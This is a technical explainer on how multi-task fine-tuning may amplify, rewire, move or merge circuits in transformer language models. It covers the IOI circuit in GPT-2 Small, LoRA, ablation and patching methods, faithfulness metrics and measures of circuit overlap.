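# How multi-task fine-tuning changes component reuse and circuit formation in language models

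## Components, circuits and fine-tuning on several tasks

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text, then often fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of examples to improve its performance on one or many tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside such models, have found that for some tasks a small part of the network performs most of the computation. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may also change which part performs that computation. Tasks trained together may come to depend on the same parts.

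### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each vector starts as a fixed code for its token, and each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it.

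A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving normalization aside, one head adds to the stream at position *i* the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier (or the same) position *j* and $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. Two further matrices, for queries and keys, determine the attention shares, and so where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over from there. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another.

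The feed-forward layer, or MLP, then works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u w_u .$$

Here *g* is a simple non-linear function, $n_u$ is the activation of neuron *u*, and $w_u$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by $n_u$. On one common reading, each neuron detects a pattern in its input, and $w_u$ is what the model has stored for that pattern.

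After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Since every block only adds to the stream, the logits are (ignoring normalization) a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token. This makes it practical to remove one part's contribution (ablation) or replace it with its value from another run (activation patching) and see how the prediction changes. A component is any part that can be ablated or patched separately, usually a head, a feed-forward layer or a neuron.

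### Circuits as graphs

The whole computation can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to a later one if the first's output contributes to the second's input. Because components share a residual stream, almost every component has an edge to every later one, but most of these edges matter little for any given task. Elhage and colleagues show how to read the strength of a connection from the weights. Multiplying the output matrix of one component by the input matrix of another gives a "virtual weight" between them. A head usually writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger space, so it can easily write to dimensions that another head doesn't read.

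A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it similarly, as a subgraph from the input to the final output matrix that is sufficient for the behaviour. The circuit depends on the choice of nodes. If the nodes are whole heads and feed-forward layers, two tasks may share a feed-forward layer but use different neurons within it, which a finer graph of neurons would show.

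### Indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

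The heads they identified follow this procedure fairly closely.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Induction Heads reach the same result by another route. They normally continue a repeated sequence (having seen A followed by B, they predict B at the next A), and they depend on Previous Token Heads, which record at each token what came just before it. In this circuit their output marks the position of the first "John".
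- S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the duplicate signal and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads also act at the end. They attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, the opposite of what the Name Movers do, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do little until someone ablates the Name Movers, then take over their function. Ablating all the Name Movers reduced performance by only 5%.

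Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The full model averages 3.56 on this measure and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. With all other heads ablated, the circuit of 26 heads comes within 0.46 of the full model, a faithfulness of 87%. Scores on IOI depend on the measure, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses. The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the feed-forward layers in the main experiments, although the model cannot do the task when every feed-forward layer after the first is ablated. A study that compares this circuit before and after fine-tuning would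 therefore miss any change in those layers.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights and may adjust every one of them. For a large model this is expensive, and each new task produces another complete copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper method. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it,

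$$W = W_0 + BA ,$$

where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and the rank *r* is small. For a square matrix as wide as those in GPT-3 (12,288 by 12,288), full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 2 adjusts about 49,000. *B* starts at zero, so the model at the start of training is exactly the pretrained one.

The fine-tuning method limits where a circuit can change. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the feed-forward layers frozen, so a feed-forward layer could behave differently only if its input changed. In later experiments, reported in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, attention-only LoRA learned less well than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights. LoRA on all layers matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

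*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods can produce weight matrices with very different structure even when they perform equally well. The paper's 2024 version reports that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the matrices, called intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning does not produce. However, a LoRA run at the very high rank of 2,048 had none. A new direction in a matrix need not mean a new circuit, but these differences are a reason not to assume that a circuit result from a LoRA run also holds for full fine-tuning.

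### One task, one after another, or together

Let $L_G$ and $L_T$ be the losses (the measures of error that training reduces) on two tasks, *G* and *T*. Single-task fine-tuning minimizes only $L_T$. Sequential fine-tuning minimizes $L_G$ first, then minimizes $L_T$ starting from the resulting weights. Joint fine-tuning minimizes $L_G + L_T$, in practice by shuffling examples of both tasks into the same batches. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call sequential fine-tuning "two-stage" training and joint fine-tuning "mixed" training.

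When a model is fine-tuned on one task and then another, the loss in the second stage does not penalize damage to the first task. In joint fine-tuning, such damage raises the loss immediately, so training favours weights that serve both tasks. This is a reason to expect more sharing from joint fine-tuning, but only if the model has limited capacity or if one solution for both tasks is easier to find than two. A large model may have enough capacity to keep the solutions separate.

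### What makes a task general

A general task is one whose computation many other tasks could use, such as storing facts or ordering numbers. A target task is a narrower task whose circuit researchers study in models trained with and without the general task.

A task can be general in this sense even if the model rarely trains on it. Detecting repeated words might make up 1% of a fine-tuning mixture and still supply the first half of what IOI needs. Another 90% might teach the model to put its answers into a fixed template, which does not help it find the unrepeated name in a sentence. Because a common task contributes more to the total loss and moves the weights further, a circuit that changes after an experiment adds a large general task could have changed because of the task's size rather than its usefulness. The natural control is to replace the general task with an unrelated one of the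 same size.

Some computations serve more than one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found that most of its heads also work on a task about the colours of listed objects, which likewise requires the model to pick one item from several and copy it. They also note that the known circuit for the "greater than" task, which requires completing a span of years with a later year, has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. So a task is general only in relation to particular target tasks. Even then, the definition covers what those tasks *could* use, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model does use it.

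### The central question

Suppose a model has to learn facts about people and answer questions about them. Its training data contain statements, such as that Barack Obama was born on August 4, 1961, and questions, such as what his birth date is. Storing the facts is the general task, because any form of question about a person could draw on them. Answering one form of question is the target task. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment with invented people. Models stored the facts whether or not they were trained jointly on both tasks, but the jointly trained models scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about people who had appeared only in statements.

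Accuracy alone is not enough to identify which components produce the answers. The jointly trained model might answer through the same heads and feed-forward layers that it uses for the statements, or it might have built a separate route that happens to work better. The central question is how adding a general task to training affects the target task's circuit.

Six outcomes are possible. The last column of the table shows how each might look if IOI were the target task.

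| Outcome | Components | Connections | In the case of IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same, with the same strength | Same | The same Name Movers copy "Mary" as strongly as before |
| Amplified | Same, with a larger effect | Same | The same Name Movers raise the logit of "Mary" further |
| Rewired | Mostly the same | Different | The Name Movers take their signal from heads other than the S-Inhibition Heads |
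| Migrated | Different | Different | Other heads copy the name, and the old Name Movers no longer matter |
| Newly formed | Perform a function that no part of the model performed before | New | A model that could not detect repeated names acquires heads that do |
| Merged | Shared with the general task, for the same function | At least partly shared | The same Duplicate Token Heads serve IOI and the general task |

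These outcomes can occur together. For example, a circuit's last step may stay in place and be amplified while its early steps move to other components. Comparing the multi-task model with the pretrained model shows the overall effect of fine-tuning, but isolating the general task's contribution requires comparing it with a model fine-tuned on the target task alone. If both fine-tuned models have the same amplified circuit, the general task has not changed that circuit.

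Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. The LessWrong post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* mentions a widespread guess that much of fine-tuning only strengthens or weakens existing abilities, and tries out a form of fine-tuning that can only do that. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports more structural change. On three mathematical tasks, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components, which suggests rewiring.

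Merging is the hardest outcome to establish, because a method that looks for one circuit will return one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with two unrelated tasks, one of them arithmetic. The circuit found for each task alone failed almost completely on the other, yet a search on an even mixture of the two tasks produced a single circuit that was faithful to both. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the other, so the search had mostly combined two mechanisms in one graph. Training on several tasks can also leave the tasks using separate components. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) used pruning to identify the heads important for each task, fine-tuned only those heads for each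 task in the last part of training, and reported better performance and generalization.

### Why the answer matters

Whether fine-tuning preserves a circuit matters partly because working out a circuit such as the one for IOI takes considerable effort, and developers rarely leave a model unchanged. The old explanation still applies if further training only amplifies the circuit. But if the function moves to other components, anyone who monitors or edits the original heads is working on components that no longer perform it, and may not notice because the model's answers can stay the same.

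The other reason is that when two tasks depend on the same components, a change meant for one can damage the other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models and found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating the circuit of a different task. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, studied heads that retrieve facts from long documents and similarly found that removing the heads most important for one extraction task broadly affected the others in the same model. Neither study fine-tuned its models, so they show that damage to one task's components can affect other tasks, but not that training causes such damage. Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, come closer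 to showing this. They found that fine-tuning typically left the underlying capabilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" over them, and that a few steps of further training on a task that needed a wrapped capability brought it back. If such a wrapper keeps a model from behaving unsafely, a developer could accidentally remove it while training the model on something that looks unrelated.

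## How ablation and patching measure what a task depends on

To tell whether fine-tuning has amplified a circuit, moved it or left it alone, researchers have to know which components the task depends on in each model. They find out by intervening. They run the model on examples of the task, replace the output of one component, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and measure how much worse the answers become. If *P* is a measure of performance, such as accuracy or the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, the effect of component *c* is

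$$\Delta_c = P(M) - P(M_{\setminus c}),$$

where $M$ is the model and $M_{\setminus c}$ is the same model with the output of *c* replaced. The size of $\Delta_c$ depends heavily on what the researcher puts in its place.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, this amounts to deleting the component. But the component's average output may not be zero, and later layers may rely on that average as a constant. Wang and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the noisy results zero ablation gave in their work on indirect object identification (IOI). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers using zero ablation therefore have to keep more components in the circuit to maintain good performance.

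Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts but keeps information they all share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because every ordinary IOI sentence contains a repeated name and an average over those sentences would still carry that fact. They computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

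Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random. The replacement is a vector the component does produce, which an average may not be, but it carries information about the other prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant vector that hurts task performance least, which they find by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, so they attribute any extra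 loss under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. They compared the methods on the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task.

| Ablation | Value put in place | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | Output on another random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
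| Mean | Average over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with the names changed | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same prompt with the names changed | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing its output with a better-chosen constant than zero removes almost nine-tenths of the loss that zero ablation causes. Counterfactual ablation comes close to the optimal method, but it requires matching prompts designed for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable ones.

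The choice between zero and mean ablation can even reverse a conclusion. An experiment posted to an online forum examined one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A feature here is a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that decomposes the model's activations into many parts meant to be easier to interpret. This feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. Zero ablation of one attention head in the same layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit in which that head drives the feature. Mean ablation of the same head increased the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation. The two methods can also agree, as ablating a different head reduced a second feature's activation by about 30% with both. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and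 its author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

Zero ablation can affect a feature when mean ablation does not, if the feature depends on a head's average output but not on how that output varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both the average and the variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. This matters for fine-tuning because training can shift a head's average output without changing the information the head carries. Zero ablation might then show a change in the circuit where mean ablation shows none.

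Two ablation methods can give different circuits without either being simply wrong. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. They examined a tiny transformer, with weights compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information unchanged and so excludes the connection from the circuit, while zero ablation destroys the information and so includes the connection. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only how the model picks the right name.

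### Resetting fine-tuned weights

Ablation measures how much a model depends on a component, regardless of whether the component acquired its function in pretraining or fine-tuning. To isolate what fine-tuning contributed, researchers can restore the component's pretrained weights and keep the fine-tuned weights everywhere else. With LoRA, this only requires setting the low-rank update *BA* to zero in that component's matrices.

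Suppose that ablating a head lowers a fine-tuned model's accuracy by 30 points, while resetting it to its pretrained weights lowers accuracy by only 1 point. The model depends on the head, but the pretrained version works nearly as well, so fine-tuning hardly needed to change it. If the reset also lowers accuracy by 30 points, the natural explanation is that the head acquired its contribution during fine-tuning. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed how earlier layers write information to the residual stream and adjusted the head to match. The pretrained head would then fail in the fine-tuned model even though it performed the same function in the original model.

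The reverse experiment helps separate these cases. Researchers put one component's fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model and measure how much of the improvement appears. If the component's update helps only when combined with other updates, adding it to the pretrained model will improve performance little, even though removing it from the fine-tuned model still hurts performance. A related method copies activations instead of weights from one model to the other.

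### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different prompt. Resample ablation does the same with a randomly chosen prompt, but patching usually uses a carefully chosen pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts and three runs.

1. The model runs on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
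2. The model runs on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and predicts "Rome".
3. The model runs on the target prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.

If the answer in the third run shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carried enough information to change the city the model names for the landmark. If the answer does not change, that information was somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat the third run over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

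The pair of prompts used in a patching experiment determines what it can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that for a prompt about the Colosseum, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that represent the language. Patching does not detect components that work the same way on both prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the output could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

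Patching can run in two directions between a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and an altered, "corrupted" one. Noising puts a component's corrupted activations into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Denoising puts a component's clean activations into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

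An experiment that patches in only one direction can miss components that the task depends on. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply correct information. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising identifies both. Restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted. If correct information from either A or B is enough, the results are reversed. Restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works.

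Sufficiency is especially easy to misread for components in late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation (denoising) recovers the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head did. If fine-tuning moved the copying step to another head, denoising the neuron would give the same result as before.

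### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections, so it measures the effect of an edge in the computational graph rather than a node.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the final logits with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. The other heads kept their original outputs. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. The researchers named these the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers, respectively. They then patched the paths from every earlier head to the queries of the Name Movers, which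 determine where those heads attend. The four heads with the largest effects were named the S-Inhibition Heads.

Path patching can distinguish structures that look identical when researchers patch whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a case in which A affects the output only through B with one in which A affects it directly and B reads A's signal and adjusts its strength. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second. The same problem arises when fine-tuning rewires a circuit. If the Name Movers start to take their signal from different heads, ablating the Name Movers may reduce performance exactly as much as before, and the change shows up only in the paths that lead to them.

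### Edge attribution patching

Patching every connection is slow. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, which gives over 11,000 connections between components, and each one needs its own run for every pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. Let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ be the activation that passes along an edge on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and let *L* be the loss or another measure of the output. The score of the edge is

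$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Each edge's score multiplies how much patching would change the activation by how quickly the loss responds to small changes in that activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give both quantities for every edge. Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit.

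The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation. It takes the slope of the loss at the clean activation and treats it as constant all the way to the corrupted one, but in a real network the slope often changes. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with true patching effects in a small transformer that completes Python documentation strings and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the scores were about twice as large as the true effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated it.

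The method also fails completely where the slope is zero. This happens when researchers measure the output by its divergence from the unpatched model's predictions, because that divergence is at its minimum before patching.

Even so, on two of three tasks, edge attribution patching recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand better than a slower search based on true patching did. A roughly correct ranking of edges is enough to find a circuit, but measuring amplification also requires the scores to be the right size. Fine-tuning can distort those sizes if *L* is the usual training loss, because the slope of that loss shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. Every edge could then receive a lower score even though the circuit works just as before. Using the logit difference as *L* avoids this particular problem, and true patching on the most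 important edges can check the scores.

A later version averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The idea comes from integrated gradients, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a response to slopes that flatten out. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this version and describes it as a more accurate approximation to patching. It still doesn't settle which circuit is right. Li and Subramani ran both this method and one that replaces the slope with a different backward signal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Anyone who compares a base model's circuit from one study with a fine-tuned model's circuit from another could easily mistake a difference between methods for an effect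 of training.

### Faithfulness

After finding a candidate circuit, researchers test it as a whole by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains. For IOI, with the logits of the right and the wrong name,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100\%,$$

where *F* stands for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and *M* for the full model. A score of 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the model does. The score can exceed 100% if the ablation removes components that worked against the answer, and it is negative if the circuit prefers the wrong name.

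High faithfulness is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, but it doesn't prove that every part is necessary, since the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for minimality (the circuit contains nothing irrelevant) and completeness (it contains everything the model uses for the task).

Wang and colleagues originally gave the IOI circuit a score of 87%. They ablated whole heads outside the circuit, although they describe the circuit as a set of connections. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in the same model with slightly different procedures. When they ablated connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and computing the mean from more reference sentences gave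 higher scores.

The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Scores for single prompts also vary enormously, and a few are in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers one name to the other, so the denominator is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

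If faithfulness fell from 87% to 75% after fine-tuning, that would be weak evidence that the circuit had changed unless both measurements used the same procedure. For mean ablation, this includes recomputing the averages in each model. The base model's average activation may be an unusual input for the fine-tuned model's later layers, so inserting it could cause damage unrelated to the circuit.

### Backup components

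Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, such as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit, as a case where either of two components is enough. Noising one component at a time makes each look less important than it is, because the other can compensate. This compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

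Backup components complicate comparisons between models because they partly compensate when a researcher ablates a head. Suppose, hypothetically, that a head raises the correct answer's logit by 10 both before and after fine-tuning. If the backups restore 7 before fine-tuning, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 3. If fine-tuning weakens the backups so that they restore only 2, ablation lowers the logit by 8. The head then appears to have been amplified, although its own contribution is the same. Fine-tuning could also strengthen the backups, which would make an unchanged head's function appear to have moved elsewhere.

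Researchers can ablate a head together with the backup heads suspected of compensating for its loss, which shows how much the group contributes. They can also patch only the direct path from the head to the logits. The other heads keep their original outputs in that experiment, so no backup head can compensate.

Backups could also explain why no single head in Gemma-2-2B mattered much to the repeated-word feature under mean ablation. Many heads that each contribute a little would produce the same result, and the study did not include the experiment that could distinguish the two explanations.

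### Different prompts, same model

A measured circuit can change without any training. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it should fail. In one variant, "Mary" occurs three times. Another adds "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding the repeated name leaves no answer, but the model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time.

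On ordinary IOI prompts, the full model's logit difference was 3.48 and the circuit's was 3.12, a faithfulness of about 90%. With "Mary" repeated, the model's logit difference fell to 2.12 and the circuit's was 2.72, so the circuit outperformed the model, with a faithfulness of 129%. With three occurrences, the model's fell to 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17, a faithfulness of 259%.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the heads that detect repetition. Ablating everything outside the circuit cuts those heads off from the repeated "Mary", so they can only detect "John" as the duplicate, which steers the circuit towards the right answer. In the full model, some of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

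They then searched for a new circuit for each variant. Both new circuits used all 26 heads of the original. The original had 110 connections, and the new ones had 120 and 130. All the added connections came from the extra occurrences of "Mary". They brought faithfulness to 77% and 78%, so the new circuits also leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

If someone had found the first circuit before fine-tuning and the second after it, the ten new connections would have looked like changes caused by fine-tuning. This could easily happen, because fine-tuning data often have their own format and researchers may test the fine-tuned model on prompts in that format. Comparing the models requires testing both on the same prompts, preferably in more than one format.

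### Attributing a change to the general task

To isolate the general task's effect on the target task, researchers need at least four models that start from the same pretrained weights: the base model, one fine-tuned only on the target task, one only on the general task, and one on both together. They ablate the general task's circuit in each model and measure how much accuracy it loses on the target task.

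The following numbers are invented. The target task is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Target accuracy | With the general task's circuit ablated | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| Target-only | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| General-only | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Joint | 90% | 50% | 40 |

Adding the general task to target training is associated with a 25-point increase in dependence on the general task's circuit, from 15 points in the target-only model to 40 in the joint model. Comparing the joint model with the base model would give an increase of 30 points, but 5 of those also appear after training on the target task alone. General training without any target examples raises dependence by 10 points, so 15 of the 25 points appear only when the model trains on both tasks.

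These 25 points alone do not show that the target task uses the circuit for the same function as the general task, because the circuit might contain components that almost any task needs. To check for this, researchers ablate random sets with the same number and kinds of components. They must also choose which circuit to ablate. They can find the general task's circuit in the base model and ablate those same components in every model, but the circuit may have moved during training. Searching for it again in each model allows for such movement but means comparing different sets of components. Reporting both results shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

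Differences in starting accuracy make the losses hard to compare. The base model in the example starts only 10 points above guessing, so a loss of 10 points takes it down to guessing. The joint model loses 40 of its 65 points above guessing, or 62%, and the target-only model loses 15 of 55, or 27%. As a share of points above guessing, the joint model's loss is still much larger than the target-only model's, but the base model's small loss is no longer a sign that it depended little on the circuit. Li and Subramani ran into this problem when they tracked circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, and they found the effects of ablation hard to interpret.

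One remedy is to compare the target-only model with an earlier checkpoint of the joint model that also scored 80%. The two then have equal accuracy but may have had different amounts of training, and no design equalizes everything. If the joint model trains on 10,000 target examples and 10,000 general ones, a model that trains only on the target examples receives half as many updates. A second pass over them equalizes the updates but doubles the model's training on the target task. Adding 10,000 examples of an unrelated task instead equalizes both, but that task may have effects of its own.

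Random variation is the remaining problem. An accuracy near 50% measured on 200 test examples, the number that Li and Subramani used, has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between losses of 10 and 15 points could be noise. The random seed, which sets the order of the training examples among other things, adds variation that more test examples cannot remove. In the forum experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the author trained the sparse autoencoder three times with different seeds and each time ablated the 50 features most associated with repetition. Accuracy fell by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points, although the language model was the same each time. Fine-tuning the language model with different seeds could produce more variation or less, so researchers have to repeat each kind of fine-tuning with several seeds and check that the gap between joint and target-only training is larger than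 the spread within each.

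## Component reuse and how it differs from overlap

Component reuse means that two tasks depend causally on the same component for the same function. Ablating a circuit can lower accuracy on both tasks even when the model uses the circuit differently for each, so a shared drop in accuracy doesn't establish reuse. Most studies measure a weaker relationship and infer reuse from it.

### What each measurement can show

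Circuit overlap compares two lists of components. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the circuits for tasks *A* and *B*, their overlap is the intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index:

$$J(C_A, C_B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A \cup C_B|}.$$

Intersection over union is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The same formula works for connections. Some papers divide by the size of one circuit instead of the size of the union, which can give a very different number. If a circuit of 10 components lies wholly inside one of 40, the intersection over union is 0.25, but dividing by the size of the smaller circuit gives 1.

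Cross-task ablation removes task *B*'s circuit and measures how much accuracy the model loses on task *A*. A large loss shows that *A* needs something in *B*'s circuit. Researchers interpret the loss by comparing it with the losses from removing *A*'s own circuit and from removing random components.

Cross-task faithfulness does the reverse. It keeps *B*'s circuit, ablates everything else and runs the model on *A*:

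$$f_{B \to A} = \frac{m_A(C_B) - m_A(\varnothing)}{m_A(M) - m_A(\varnothing)},$$

where $m_A$ is performance on *A*, *M* is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that *B*'s circuit performs *A* as well as the full model does. This measure has a direction, which overlap lacks. The circuit for a hard task may contain everything an easier task needs, while the easier task's circuit fails on the hard one.

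None of these measurements identifies a component's function, so researchers have to examine what it does in each task, for example by checking whether an attention head copies whichever word it attends to in both. They can also patch a component's activation from one task into a run on the other. If the component carries the same signal in the same form in both tasks, the model's answer on the second task should change predictably.

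### Overlap by chance

Two circuits overlap somewhat even if researchers pick their components at random. Suppose each contains a random 10% of a model's components. A given component has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of being in both and of 0.19 of being in at least one, so the expected intersection over union is about 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. For circuits that each contain a share *p* of the model, it is about

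$$\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.03 for circuits that contain 5% of the model, 0.18 for 30% and 0.33 for 50%. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore four times the chance level for circuits that contain 10% of the model, but barely above it for circuits that contain 30%.

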